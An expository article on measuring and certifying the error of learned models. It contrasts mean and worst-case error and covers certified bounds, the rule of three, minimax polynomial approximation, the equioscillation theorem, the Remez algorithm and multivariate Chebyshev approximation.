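# Worst-case and average error in certifying the safety of learned models

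## Mean error, worst-case error and the domain they refer to

A learned model is a function whose parameters a computer has adjusted to fit data. Such models now stand in for slow physical simulations and for human decisions, and anyone who relies on one wants to know how wrong it can be. Test reports usually give the average difference between the model's output and the correct output over some thousands of test inputs. That average can be tiny while the model is badly wrong on a few inputs, and the safety of a system may depend on those few. Mathematicians in approximation theory, which covers how well simple functions can imitate complicated ones, have studied the largest error as well as the average since Pafnuty Chebyshev's papers of the 1850s. Their definitions apply to learned models almost unchanged.

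### Three measures of error

The reference function f gives the correct or trusted output for every input, such as the true sine of an angle or the result of a full simulation. The size of the error of a model p at an input x is |f(x) − p(x)|. The input domain D is the stated set of inputs that a claim about the model covers.

The mean error averages this size over inputs drawn from some distribution on D. For n test inputs it is

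mean error = (1/n) Σ |f(xᵢ) − p(xᵢ)|.

The root-mean-square error averages the squares and then takes the root:

root-mean-square error = √[ (1/n) Σ (f(xᵢ) − p(xᵢ))² ].

The worst-case error involves no distribution at all. It is the largest error anywhere in the domain (strictly, the least upper bound, if no single input attains it):

worst-case error = max |f(x) − p(x)| over all x in D.

Suppose a model predicts the temperature of a boiler at 100 valve settings, all equally common. It is off by 0.01 degrees at 99 of them and by 5 degrees at the remaining one. The mean error is about 0.06 degrees, the root-mean-square error is about 0.50 degrees, and the worst-case error is 5 degrees.

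Squaring gives the bad setting more weight, which is why the second figure is so much larger than the first. *Mean absolute error and root mean square error*, a paper on ocean forecasts, shows that the square of the root-mean-square error equals the square of the mean error plus the variance of the error sizes. In the boiler example, the variance supplies nearly all of the total. Modellers have argued for two centuries about which average to prefer. According to Hodson (2022), in *Root-mean-square error (RMSE) or mean absolute error (MAE)*, the choice depends on how the errors are distributed. The root-mean-square error suits errors that follow the normal bell curve, and the mean error suits the Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails. Both averages describe a typical error, so a reader who saw only the 0.50 would not guess that the error reaches 5 at the bad setting.

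### What one measure implies about another

An average cannot exceed the largest of the numbers that go into it. So for every distribution of inputs on D,

mean error ≤ root-mean-square error ≤ worst-case error.

A limit on the worst-case error therefore holds for every user of the model, however often each input occurs, as long as the inputs stay inside D. No number smaller than the worst-case error would hold for every user. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024), a survey of decision-making under uncertain probabilities, states that the largest expected loss over all distributions on a set equals the largest loss on the set. The expected loss reaches that value when the distribution puts all its weight on the worst point.

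The mean error places no upper limit on the worst-case error. Suppose the reference function is 0 on the interval from 0 to 1, and the model is also 0 except on a stretch one millionth wide, where it rises in a straight line to 1,000 and falls in a straight line back to 0. For inputs spread evenly over the interval, the mean error is the area of that triangle, 0.0005, while the worst-case error is 1,000. A spike 100 times as tall and one ten-thousandth as wide would divide the mean error by 100 and multiply the worst-case error by 100.

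Ruling out such spikes requires more information about the functions, most commonly a Lipschitz constant, which is a limit L on how fast the error can change as the input moves. On the unit interval, an error that reaches M then needs a distance of at least M/L to fall back to zero. If M is no larger than L, the mean error must be at least M²/(2L), so M is at most √(2L × mean error). With L = 1 and a mean error of 0.0005, the error cannot exceed about 0.032 anywhere on the interval. For the spike, L is two billion, and the same formula allows errors up to about 1,400.

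### The sampled maximum and the certified bound

Nobody can run a model at every point of a continuous domain, so a published "maximum error" is often one of two other numbers. The sampled maximum is the largest error among the inputs tested. It can only understate the worst case. A certified bound is a number that someone has proved to be at least as large as the worst case. The true value lies between them:

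sampled maximum ≤ worst-case error ≤ certified bound.

In *Efficient Error Certification for Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, Eiras, Bibi and colleagues (2023) used a laptop to compute lower and upper bounds on the worst-case error of four networks. A physics-informed neural network is trained to satisfy a differential equation. Its residual is the amount by which it fails the equation at a given place and time, so any nonzero residual is an error. For the lower bound, they took the largest squared residual among 10,000 random points, then among a million. For the certified upper bound, they enclosed the network's output between linear functions and repeatedly split the domain where the gap between the bound and the samples was widest.

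| Equation | Sampled maximum, 10,000 points | Sampled maximum, 1,000,000 points | Certified bound | Time for the bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burgers | 0.00123 | 0.0180 | 0.103 | 3 days |
| Schrödinger | 0.000728 | 0.000767 | 0.00555 | 14 days |
| Allen–Cahn | 10.74 | 10.76 | 10.84 | 8 days |
| Diffusion–sorption | 0.00110 | 21.09 | 21.34 | 28 days |

In the last row, for an equation used in modelling groundwater pollution, ten thousand samples gave an estimate of the worst case some 19,000 times too small. A million samples and the certificate together place the true worst case between 21.09 and 21.34. In the Schrödinger row, the two ends of the range differ by a factor of seven, and it is not known whether the samples missed a peak or the bound is loose. These bounds apply only to the residual. Eiras and colleagues found that large residuals went with large errors in the solution for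 the Burgers equation, but they did not prove a link.

A low training loss does not help close the gap when the loss is computed at sampled points. *Pointwise Error Estimates for Numerical Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2026) points out that the value of a physics-informed neural network at an unsampled point can change arbitrarily without changing the loss.

Certified bounds have the opposite weakness, because they can be correct but too loose to be useful. Roy, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted search shows that random-device testing underestimates worst-case error*, simulated neural networks that run partly on optical hardware. Thirty-two properties of the hardware, such as the alignment of a mask, can each vary within a tolerance. The input domain is the 32-dimensional box formed by these tolerances, and each point in it represents one device that would pass inspection. For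 two models, Roy and colleagues computed a certified bound on boxes of different sizes. With every tolerance shrunk to half a per cent of its full width, the bound was at most 9% above the highest error they had found. At one per cent, it was more than double the highest error found, and on the full box it was at least 600 million times as large.

### What a run of clean tests shows

Random testing can bound how often a model fails, where a failure is an error above some chosen threshold. If failures occur at rate q, the chance that N independent tests all pass is (1 − q)ᴺ. The largest q for which this chance is at least 5% is q = 1 − 0.05^(1/N), or roughly 3/N, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. This gives the rule of three, which states that after no failures in N independent tests, one can be 95% confident that the failure rate is at most about 3/N.

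Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged fellow surgeons to use the rule of three, which they credited to a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley. They collected published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injury to a major blood vessel. Depending on the series, the upper limit on the rate of such injuries still ranged from 4 in 1,000 operations to 12 in 100. The rule is a good approximation when there are more than 30 cases and a tolerable one when there are fewer. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), a protocol for evaluating AI systems, uses the exact formula. It reports 0 false admissions among 20 components, which gives an upper limit of 13.9%, compared with 15% under the rule of three.

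The tests must be independent and come from the distribution that the claim is about. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, states both conditions for red-team tests, in which testers try to provoke harmful output from an AI model. If both conditions hold, a clean result on 520 prompts excludes harm rates above about 0.6% but does little to distinguish between lower rates. Kaur calculated that a model with a harm rate of 1 in 1,000 would produce the clean result 0.77 times as often as a model with half that rate.

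The rule does not give the size or location of the failures. Its threshold can be the sampled maximum itself, so the 10,000 points in the diffusion–sorption test support the claim, with 95% confidence, that at most 0.03% of the domain has a squared residual above 0.0011. That claim may well be true, but the squared residual reaches 21 somewhere in the rest of the domain. Nuclear engineers use a version of the same argument called the Wilks limit. With 95% confidence, the largest result of 59 random simulation runs exceeds at least 95% of all possible results, but the argument places no bound on the remaining results.

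To measure how much random testing can miss, Roy and colleagues tested 1,000 random devices for each of 120 models, then searched the tolerance box for devices with larger errors. Their search methods follow the gradient of the error or derive better candidates from earlier ones. In every model, the search found a device whose error was 1.06 to 2.71 times the largest error among the random ones. Because none of the 1,000 random devices had an error that large, the upper confidence limit on the share of such devices in the box is 0.37% (from a two-sided interval; the rule of three gives 0.3%). For four models they tested 100,000 random devices, which lowered the limit to 0.0037%, and again none was as bad as the device found by the search. In 11 models of a heat exchanger, the error in mean pressure was at most 1% for every random device but exceeded 1% for the device found by the search.

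This was a simulation, and Roy and colleagues chose tolerances they considered representative rather than measuring them on real hardware. Each error is an average over test samples, so the search looked for the worst device, not the worst sample on that device. The error it found is only the largest among the cases it tried. It chose those cases better than chance would, but a worse device may exist.

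### A worst case belongs to a domain

*Minimax polynomial approximation*, a page from the manual of a computer algebra program, gives a polynomial of degree 10 that approximates the sine of x for x between 0 and 2π with a worst-case error of 0.00000585. It is called a minimax approximation because no other polynomial of degree 10 or less has a smaller worst-case error on that interval. The equioscillation theorem determines the pattern its largest errors must follow. Bemporad (2026) fits neural networks by the same criterion in *Worst-case Nonlinear Regression with Error Bounds*. In game theory, minimax describes a strategy that minimizes a player's largest possible loss against an opponent, and in statistics it describes an estimator that minimizes the largest expected loss over all values of an unknown parameter. In minimax approximation, the maximum is taken over inputs and the minimum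 over the functions available for the fit, with no opponent or random data involved.

The sine polynomial becomes very inaccurate outside its interval. At 3π and 4π the sine is 0, but the polynomial gives about −4.6 and −475. Its worst-case error over all real numbers is infinite, since a non-constant polynomial grows without limit. No amount of testing between 0 and 2π would reveal this, and a certificate for that interval would remain valid.

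In the short essay *Minimizing worst case error*, a programmer keeps facing this objection. The programmer extends the range of valid inputs, the critic asks about mistyped ones, and eventually the program returns 0 for everything. Its error then never exceeds 1 on any input, but the program is useless. The essay concludes that leaving out far-fetched inputs may be quite reasonable, but that doing so is a tacit judgement of probability. Choosing the boundary of D therefore makes even the worst-case error depend on an assumed distribution of inputs. Numerical programmers deal with this by stating the boundary explicitly. For example, Arm (2019) gives the interval, −π/2 to π/2, directly below the degree of the polynomial in the file that computes the coefficients of a sine routine.

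A claim about a model's error can be checked if it gives the average error, the worst-case error, where the worst case occurs and how many evaluations it took to find. For the heat-exchanger models that Roy and colleagues trained from scratch on random devices, the average error was about 0.35% with every hardware setting at the centre of its tolerance, and slightly less on the average random device. The worst-case error was at least 1.18%, averaged over five training runs, with no usable upper bound. In the model whose settings they examined, it occurred on a device with almost perfect alignment and unusually sharp masks, which an engineer looking for the most degraded hardware would have overlooked. The full search took 16,256 evaluations per model, against 1,000 for the random test.

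## Fitting a curve with a polynomial: where the largest errors sit

We can tell from a polynomial's errors whether it is the minimax approximation. The lecture notes *Introduction to Approximation Theory* work out the simplest case, a constant fitted to eˣ between 0 and 1. The curve rises from 1 to e, about 2.718. A constant c misses it by c − 1 at the left end and by e − c at the right end, so changing c to shrink one error enlarges the other. The larger of the two is smallest when they are equal, at c = (1 + e)/2, or about 1.859. The constant is then about 0.859 too high at the left end and 0.859 too low at the right end.

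A polynomial of higher degree has more coefficients to adjust, so it can balance the error at more points. By the equioscillation theorem, when a polynomial of degree at most n is fitted to a continuous curve on an interval with the smallest possible worst-case error, the error reaches its maximum size at n + 2 or more points, alternating between too high and too low.

### The equioscillation theorem

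Let f be a continuous function on the interval from a to b, let p be a polynomial of degree at most n, and let E be the worst-case error of p on that interval. Then p is the minimax approximation to f if and only if there are n + 2 points, a ≤ x₀ < x₁ < … < xₙ₊₁ ≤ b, at which

f(xᵢ) − p(xᵢ) = λ(−1)ⁱE, with λ equal to 1 at all the points or −1 at all of them.

The error must reach its largest size at n + 2 or more points, and its sign must alternate from each point to the next. A polynomial of degree n has n + 1 coefficients, so there must be at least one more point than there are coefficients. The constant above has one coefficient and two points. The degree-10 approximation to the sine has eleven coefficients, so its error must reach 0.00000585 in size at twelve or more points between 0 and 2π.

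Counting zeros proves that equioscillation is sufficient. Suppose that the error of p alternates as described, but that another polynomial q, also of degree at most n, has a worst-case error smaller than E. Write the difference between the two polynomials as

p − q = (f − q) − (f − p).

At each of the n + 2 points, f − p has size E and f − q is smaller in size, so p − q has the opposite sign to f − p. Since f − p alternates in sign over these points, p − q does too, and it must cross zero at least n + 1 times. But p − q has degree at most n, so it can have more than n zeros only if it is zero everywhere. In that case q equals p and is no better, so q cannot exist.

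The proof that equioscillation is necessary shows how to improve any polynomial that lacks it. *Equioscillation, Part 2*, from the same course, takes a polynomial p whose points of largest error, of size E, fall into at most n + 1 groups, with the sign of the error constant within each group and alternating from one group to the next. There are at most n gaps between neighbouring groups, so a polynomial of degree at most n can have one zero in each gap and no others, with its overall sign chosen to match the error on every group. Adding a small multiple of this polynomial to p reduces the error at every one of the worst points. Away from those points the error was already below E by some margin, and it stays below E if the multiple is small enough. The new polynomial therefore has a worst-case error below E, so p was not the minimax approximation.

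The theorem also implies that there is only one minimax approximation of each degree. If there were two, their average would have a worst-case error no larger than theirs, so it would also be a minimax approximation and would equioscillate. At each of its n + 2 extreme points, the average of the two errors has size E. Neither error can be larger than E in size, so both errors must be E or both must be −E. The two polynomials therefore agree at n + 2 points, which is enough to make polynomials of degree n identical.

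### From steam engines to a proof

Engineers wanted small worst-case errors before mathematicians had a theory of them. In *The Theory of Best Approximation of Functions*, Goncharov traces the idea to Jean-Victor Poncelet, a French military engineer who needed a quick substitute for √(a² + b²) when calculating the efficiency of machines. In 1835 Poncelet published the formula 0.960a + 0.398b, where a is the larger number. The formula has two coefficients, and its relative error reaches the same size at three points, with alternating sign: −4% when b is 0, +4% when b is about 0.41 times a, and −4% when b equals a.

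Chebyshev knew Poncelet's formulas and came to the general problem through the linkages of rods that James Watt had used to guide a steam engine's piston in a nearly straight line. In a memoir presented in January 1853, he stated that the error of the best polynomial reaches its largest size at least n + 2 times. He introduced this fact with "as is known", gave no proof, and did not mention the signs of these errors. He proved the count in a second memoir, from 1857. The alternation of signs appears in a paper by Blichfeldt in 1901, in Kirchberger's dissertation at Göttingen in 1902, and in its modern form in a book by Émile Borel in 1905.

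Historians and mathematicians disagree about who deserves credit for the theorem. *The life, work and legacy of P. L. Chebyshev* (2021) attributes the full theorem, including the signs, to Chebyshev. Pachón and Trefethen (2008), in *Barycentric-Remez Algorithms for Best Polynomial Approximation in the Chebfun System*, write that Borel was the first to prove it. Goncharov found nothing about the signs in Chebyshev's collected works but notes that Chebyshev may still have known about them. Goldsztejn's survey, *Optimality Conditions for Multivariate Chebyshev Approximation* (2023), reports a consensus that Chebyshev knew the theorem and Borel eventually proved it.

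### A straight line fitted to the exponential curve

On the interval from −1 to 1, eˣ rises from 0.368 to 2.718 and bends upwards throughout. *On Min-Max affine approximants of convex or concave real valued functions* (2018) describes a direct construction of the minimax line for a curve that bends in only one direction. The line lies halfway between the chord joining the ends of the curve and the tangent parallel to that chord.

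The chord has slope (e − 1/e)/2, or 1.1752. The slope of eˣ is eˣ itself, so the parallel tangent touches the curve where eˣ = 1.1752, which is at x = 0.1614. At that point the chord is 0.5576 above the curve. The halfway line is therefore 0.2788 too low at both ends and 0.2788 too high at 0.1614. These are the three alternating points that the theorem requires for a polynomial of degree 1. The line is 1.2643 + 1.1752x, and another set of lecture notes, *Best Approximation*, gives the same coefficients and largest error, 0.279.

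The least-squares line minimises the root-mean-square error instead. Driscoll and Braun derive it in *Orthogonal polynomials*, a chapter of a numerical computing textbook, as sinh(1) + (3/e)x, or 1.1752 + 1.1036x. The constant term is also the slope of the minimax line, because both equal half the difference between e and 1/e. In the comparison below, a positive error means the line is too low.

| | Least-squares line | Minimax line |
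|---|---|---|
| Equation | 1.175 + 1.104x | 1.264 + 1.175x |
| Error at −1 | 0.296 | 0.279 |
| Extreme error inside the interval | −0.180, at 0.099 | −0.279, at 0.161 |
| Error at 1 | 0.439 | 0.279 |
| Root-mean-square error | 0.162 | 0.190 |
| Worst-case error | 0.439 | 0.279 |

Changing from the least-squares line to the minimax line lowers the worst-case error by 37% but raises the root-mean-square error by 17%. The least-squares line is closer to the curve everywhere between about −0.58 and 0.70, which is 64% of the interval. Its error exceeds the minimax line's largest error, 0.279, on only 7% of the interval, in two short stretches at the ends.

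On the interval from 0 to 1, *Introduction to Least Squares Approximation* gives root-mean-square errors of 0.063 for least squares and 0.072 for minimax. The corresponding worst-case errors are 0.155 and 0.106. Halving the input domain cuts the smallest achievable worst-case error from 0.279 to 0.106, a larger reduction than changing the fitting method gave on the full interval.

### Why least squares does worst at the ends

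The function x² on the interval from −1 to 1 shows the mechanism with simpler numbers. Its least-squares line is the constant 1/3, with errors of 2/3 at both ends and −1/3 in the middle. Its minimax line is the constant 1/2, with errors of 1/2 at both ends and −1/2 in the middle. Least squares minimizes the average squared error over the whole interval, and the error of its fit is large only on narrow stretches near the ends. Raising the constant would reduce those errors but slightly increase the error across the wide middle, and the root-mean-square error would rise.

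For higher degrees, the Legendre polynomials describe the pattern. There is one for each degree, and the product of any two different ones averages to zero between −1 and 1. Any smooth function is a sum of multiples of them. Driscoll and Braun show that the least-squares polynomial of degree n consists of the terms up to degree n, so the error is the sum of the remaining terms. For smooth functions the multiples shrink quickly, so the first omitted term dominates and the error looks like the Legendre polynomial of degree n + 1. That polynomial has its largest size, 1, at the two ends, and its peaks are lower towards the middle. The degree-10 polynomial has a size of about 0.25 at the centre.

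Driscoll and Braun also give the integral of the square of each Legendre polynomial. For degree n + 1, it implies a mean square of 1/(2n + 3) over the interval. The ratio of largest error to root-mean-square error is therefore about

√(2n + 3),

which is 2.2 for a line, 4.6 for degree 9 and 14 for degree 99. As the degree rises, the root-mean-square error of a least-squares fit becomes a poorer guide to what happens at the ends, even though both errors may be falling.

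For eˣ, the first omitted term is 0.358 times the Legendre polynomial of degree 2, and the next is 0.070 times the one of degree 3. The two terms add up at x = 1 and partly cancel at x = −1, which is why the error is larger at x = 1 (0.439) than at x = −1 (0.296). This also explains why the actual ratio is 2.7 rather than the 2.2 that the first term alone would give.

The minimax error of a smooth function resembles a Chebyshev polynomial instead. The Chebyshev polynomial of degree m is

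Tₘ(x) = cos(m arccos x).

As x runs from −1 to 1, the angle m arccos x covers a range of mπ, so its cosine, Tₘ(x), reaches 1 or −1 at m + 1 points, alternating between them. As Goldsztejn explains, these equal, alternating peaks make Tₘ itself the error of a minimax fit. Dividing Tₙ₊₁ by 2ⁿ gives a polynomial that begins with xⁿ⁺¹. Subtracting it from xⁿ⁺¹ leaves the best approximation to xⁿ⁺¹ of degree at most n, with a worst-case error of exactly 1/2ⁿ. For x², the best approximation is the constant 1/2 found above. The ratio of largest to root-mean-square error is 1.46 for T₂ and approaches √2, about 1.41, as the degree rises. It is 1.47 for the minimax line fitted to eˣ.

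Taylor polynomials, which match a function and its derivatives at one point, are even less accurate near the ends of the interval. The line 1 + x matches eˣ exactly at 0 but is 0.718 too low at 1. For cubics, *Best Approximation* gives a largest error of 0.0516 for the Taylor polynomial and 0.00553 for the minimax polynomial.

### A lower bound from three errors

In 1910 the Belgian mathematician Charles-Jean de la Vallée Poussin proved a result that applies to any polynomial, whether or not it is a minimax approximation. Suppose that the error of a polynomial p of degree at most n has alternating signs at n + 2 ordered points y₀, …, yₙ₊₁, with sizes that need not be equal. Then

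smallest |f(yᵢ) − p(yᵢ)| ≤ minimax error ≤ worst-case error of p.

The proof uses the same zero count. If some polynomial q had errors smaller in size than all of p's errors at the n + 2 points, p − q would alternate in sign there and have at least n + 1 zeros, too many for a nonzero polynomial of degree at most n. When p's errors at these points all equal its worst-case error in size, the lower and upper bounds on the minimax error are equal, so p must be the minimax approximation. *Approximation Theory and the Design of Fast Algorithms* (2013) therefore derives the sufficient half of the equioscillation theorem from this bound.

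The least-squares line has errors of 0.296, −0.180 and 0.439 at three ordered points. Because these errors alternate in sign, no straight line can have a worst-case error below 0.180 on this interval, and the smallest achievable worst-case error is at most 0.439. The lower limit required evaluating the function and the line at only three points, but the upper limit depends on the error over the whole interval.

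The lower limit shows whether a model is badly fitted or too simple. If a user needs a worst-case error of at most 0.1, the three errors show that no straight line will achieve it, so the user needs a larger class of functions or a smaller domain. For eˣ, the minimax errors in *Best Approximation* fall quickly as the degree rises, from 0.279 for a line to 0.045 for a quadratic, 0.00055 for degree 4 and less than one billionth by degree 9.

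For a function with a sharp corner, the error falls much more slowly as the degree rises. Pachón and Trefethen cite an upper bound of πL/(2(n + 1)) on the minimax error of degree n for functions on the interval from −1 to 1 with Lipschitz constant L. For the absolute value function |x|, whose Lipschitz constant is 1, the minimax error is about 0.28/n at high degrees, so getting it down to 0.001 takes a polynomial of degree about 280.

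### Remez's exchange algorithm

The construction with a chord and a tangent works only for lines and for curves that bend one way. In 1934 the mathematician Evgeny Remez published a general method. It moves a set of n + 2 points, called a reference, until they are where the largest errors of the minimax polynomial occur.

1. Choose a starting reference x₀ < x₁ < … < xₙ₊₁.
2. Find the polynomial p and the number h for which f(xᵢ) − p(xᵢ) = (−1)ⁱh at every point of the reference. This means solving n + 2 linear equations for n + 2 unknowns, namely the n + 1 coefficients and h.
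3. Search the whole interval for the point where the error of p is largest.
4. If the largest error equals the size of h, within a chosen tolerance, stop. Otherwise, put the new point into the reference in place of an old one, so that the signs still alternate, and return to step 2.

The new point normally replaces the nearest old point whose error has the same sign. If the new point lies beyond one end of the reference and its error has the opposite sign to the error at that end, it replaces the point at the other end. Remez also proposed a second version that replaces the whole reference in each round with peaks of the error that alternate in sign, including the largest. Both versions converge quadratically for a twice-differentiable function, so the number of correct digits roughly doubles every round in the second version and every n + 2 rounds in the first.

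To fit a line to eˣ on [−1, 1], we start with the points −1, 0 and 1. The equations give the line 1.2715 + 1.1752x, with errors of 0.2715, −0.2715 and 0.2715 at those points. The largest error on the interval is −0.2861, at x = 0.1614, so by de la Vallée Poussin's bound the minimax error lies between 0.2715 and 0.2861. The error at this new point has the same sign as the error at 0, so the new point replaces 0. Solving the equations again gives the line 1.2643 + 1.1752x, with errors of size 0.2788 at the three points and no larger error elsewhere on the interval. One exchange is enough because the first line already had the right slope.

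For a quadratic, the first round starts from the points −1, −0.5, 0.5 and 1 and places the minimax error between 0.0443 and 0.0455. Both inner points then have to move to the nearby peaks of the error, and the second round gives a minimax error of 0.0450.

The size of h increases in every round until the method converges, and it is always a valid lower bound on the minimax error. The largest error found in step 3 is an upper bound only if the search finds the true maximum, which makes step 3 the difficult one. Gene Golub and Lyle Smith, who published a program for the method in 1971, reported that most of the programming effort went into locating the peaks. Programs of that period fitted a small parabola near each old point and moved to its tip, which was fast but could miss a peak elsewhere. A program that misses the highest peak may stop too early and report only the largest error among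 the points it checked.

Pachón and Trefethen solved the problem of finding the largest error for polynomials in one variable. They represent the error as one or more polynomials, split the interval into pieces, and compute every point where the derivative is zero. The largest error must be at one of those points, at a boundary between pieces, or at an end of the interval. With this search, their program found the best approximation of degree 100 to e^|x| in 0.7 seconds. The program typically needs five to ten rounds. In 1934, three students at the University of Kiev did Remez's calculations by hand, reaching degree 11 for |x| with coefficients correct to about four places. Researchers have since used similar exchange methods to train neural networks, but no comparable search for the largest error is available for these networks.

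### Fits trained on an average

Equal alternating errors identify the minimax polynomial, and a polynomial fitted by another criterion need not have them. The error of a least-squares fit alternates in sign, but its peaks can have very different heights. This error has zero average when multiplied by any polynomial of degree at most n. If it changed sign at n or fewer places, some polynomial of degree at most n would change sign at the same places, and the product of the two would have a non-zero average. The error must therefore change sign at least n + 1 times, which provides the n + 2 alternating points for de la Vallée Poussin's bound.

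Unequal error peaks leave room to reduce the largest error. Raising the least-squares line for eˣ by 0.13 reduces its largest error from 0.439 to about 0.31. Raising the minimax line by 0.01 reduces the errors at the two ends to 0.269 but increases the one in the middle to 0.289. By the zero count, no adjustment of the coefficients can reduce all three. Reducing the worst error of a minimax fit at one input, without enlarging the class of functions, therefore creates a larger error at another.

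More data of the same kind does not turn a least-squares fit into a minimax fit. Driscoll and Braun fitted lines to eˣ at equally spaced points. With 15 points, the fit was 1.202 + 1.118x, with a largest error of 0.398 on the interval. With 150 points, it was 1.178 + 1.105x, with a largest error of 0.436. The largest error increased because the smaller sample, which included both ends of the interval, gave them more weight than they have in the continuous average. As the number of points grows, the largest error approaches 0.439.

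Changing the weights deliberately has more effect. Driscoll and Braun also describe a form of least squares that multiplies the squared error by 1/√(1 − x²), a weight that grows towards the ends of the interval. For eˣ it gives the line 1.266 + 1.130x, which has a largest error of 0.322 and an ordinary root-mean-square error of 0.187. The method still minimises an average squared error, but over a distribution with more inputs near the ends. This removes most of the gap between the largest error of the ordinary least-squares line, 0.439, and the smallest that any line can achieve, 0.279.

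The choice of inputs matters even more for interpolation, in which a polynomial of degree n passes through n + 1 points of the curve. The error at those points is zero, so testing only there would miss any error elsewhere. In 1901 Carl Runge showed that with equally spaced points the error between them can grow exponentially with the degree, even for very smooth functions. A standard example is 1/(1 + 25x²), which stays between 0 and 1. The polynomial of degree 10 that matches it at eleven equally spaced points from −1 to 1 is off by 1.92 near x = 0.94, while the constant 0.52 is off by at most 0.49 anywhere on that interval.

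Interpolation at the Chebyshev points, cos(jπ/n) for j from 0 to n, avoids the large errors that equally spaced points can cause near the ends of the interval, because Chebyshev points are closer together there. *Six Myths of Polynomial Interpolation and Quadrature* (Trefethen, 2011) cites a theorem that the worst-case error of Chebyshev interpolation is at most 2 + (2/π) log(n + 1) times the minimax error. For degree 100, this factor is 4.9. In nine test cases of degree 10, Pachón and Trefethen found that the worst-case error of Chebyshev interpolation was 1.9 to 2.9 times that of the minimax polynomial.

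Trefethen doubts that this gain is always worth having. His example approximates |x − 1/4|, which has a corner at 1/4, by polynomials of degree 100. The minimax polynomial's error alternates between about −0.0027 and 0.0027 at 102 points across the interval. The interpolating polynomial has roughly twice the worst-case error but is far more accurate over about 95% of the range. Trefethen concludes that the better choice depends on the application, since some users need a worst-case guarantee and others would be giving up accuracy almost everywhere for a small gain in one place. The same trade-off exists for the line fitted to eˣ, where least squares is more accurate for 64% of inputs, so whether to compare the two fits by mean or worst-case error also depends on the user's needs.

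All these guarantees depend on a limit to how many zeros the difference between two members of the class can have. Polynomials in one variable have such a limit, but polynomials in several variables do not, and neither do neural networks in general. The definitions of minimax error and worst-case error still apply to those models, but the rule of n + 2 alternating points does not.

### When the ends are not the worst points

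For a minimax polynomial of degree n, both ends of the interval are certain to be among the points of largest error if the derivative of f of order n + 1 exists and is never zero on the interval. Under that condition, the slope of the error can be zero at no more than n points. Inside the interval, the error can reach its full size only where its slope is zero, so at most n of the n + 2 required points are inside, and the other two must be the ends. Every derivative of eˣ is positive, so eˣ meets the condition for all degrees, but a tester can't assume from this example that the largest errors will be at the ends for functions that don't meet it.

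Without it, the ends may be where the fit is best. *Approximation Theory for Matrices* gives the example of sin(Nπx) on the interval from 0 to 1, for which the best polynomial of low degree is zero. With N = 5, the sine alternates between 1 and −1 at 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. These five alternating peaks are enough to show that no cubic has a worst-case error below 1, so the zero polynomial is the best fit up to degree 3. (The paper states that this works up to degree N, but N alternating peaks are enough only up to degree N − 2.) The error is 0 at both ends and at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, so a tester who checked only those six points would measure no error.

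## Several inputs: a robot arm and the limits of the alternation rule

The equioscillation theorem relies on the points of an interval being ordered and on a polynomial having a limited number of zeros. Neither condition holds for a model with two inputs, because the points of a square have no natural order and the polynomial x − y, which has degree 1, is zero along a whole diagonal.

### The Haar condition and Mairhuber's theorem

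Suppose a fit combines m fixed functions, called basis functions, with m adjustable coefficients. The basis functions satisfy the Haar condition on a domain if every combination of them other than the zero function is zero at fewer than m points. Equivalently, for any m different points and any m target values, exactly one combination takes those values at those points. The powers 1, x, …, xⁿ satisfy the condition on an interval. Alfréd Haar proved that every continuous reference function has a single minimax fit if and only if the basis functions satisfy the condition.

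In 1956 John Mairhuber proved that two or more basis functions can satisfy the Haar condition only on a domain that is a circle or part of one, possibly bent or stretched, so they can satisfy it on an interval but not on a square.

The basis functions 1, x and y do not satisfy the Haar condition on a square. The condition requires the 3 × 3 determinant with columns (1, x, y), one for each of three distinct points, never to be zero. If two of the points trade places by moving around each other without meeting, two columns swap and the determinant changes sign, so it must be zero at some moment on the way. This happens when the three points lie on a line. The same argument works for any basis functions on any domain where two points have room to pass each other, which they do not have on an interval.

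The Haar condition can fail even on a curve. The functions 1, x and y satisfy it on a circle, because a straight line cuts a circle at most twice. They don't satisfy it on an S-shaped curve that some line crosses three times. *Uniqueness of solutions in multivariate Chebyshev approximation problems* (2019) lists as an open question which domains guarantee uniqueness for polynomials of a given degree in several variables.

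Goldsztejn constructs a function on the square [−1, 1]² with infinitely many minimax fits of the form a + bx + cy. (Such functions are called affine, and their graphs are planes.) The function is

f(x, y) = (2s² − 1) e^(−10|x − y|), where s = (x + y)/2.

The function equals 1 at both ends of the diagonal x = y and −1 at the centre, and it quickly approaches 0 away from the diagonal. An affine function's value at the centre is the average of its values at the two ends, so no affine function can have an error below 1 at all three points. The zero function has a worst-case error of exactly 1, and so does c(x − y) for any c between −0.49 and 0.49, because it is zero on the diagonal and its error elsewhere never exceeds 1. For inputs spread evenly over the square, the mean error is about 0.06 when c is 0 and more than five times as large when c is 0.49. A developer who looked only at the worst-case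 error would have no reason to choose between these fits.

### Kolmogorov's criterion and the convex-hull condition

Andrey Kolmogorov published a test in 1948 that doesn't require ordering the inputs or counting zeros. An extreme point of a fit is an input where the error reaches its largest size. Kolmogorov's criterion is that a fit is a minimax approximation if and only if no combination of the basis functions has the same sign as the error at every extreme point.

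If such a combination exists, adding a small multiple of it to the fit lowers the worst-case error, as in the one-variable proof. Conversely, if another fit has a smaller worst-case error, the change from the old fit to the better one must have the same sign as the old error at every extreme point, so this change is itself such a combination.

The criterion is hard to check directly, because it concerns infinitely many combinations. An equivalent condition involves only a finite set of weights. Let φ(x) be the list of values of the m basis functions at x, and let σᵢ be 1 where the error is positive and −1 where it is negative. The fit is a minimax approximation if and only if there are extreme points x₁, …, xₖ, with k at most m + 1, and nonnegative weights λᵢ that add up to 1, for which

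λ₁σ₁φ(x₁) + … + λₖσₖφ(xₖ) = 0.

The convex hull of a set of vectors is the set of their weighted averages with nonnegative weights. The equation therefore means that zero lies in the convex hull of the signed basis vectors. If zero lies outside the hull, the hull's nearest point to zero gives the coefficients of a combination that matches all the signs. *Optimality conditions in terms of alternance* (2014) uses this point to find the direction in which the worst-case error falls fastest. The limit of m + 1 points comes from Carathéodory's theorem on convex hulls. Goldsztejn traces versions of the condition to Kirchberger's 1903 work and to a 1961 paper by Rivlin and Shapiro.

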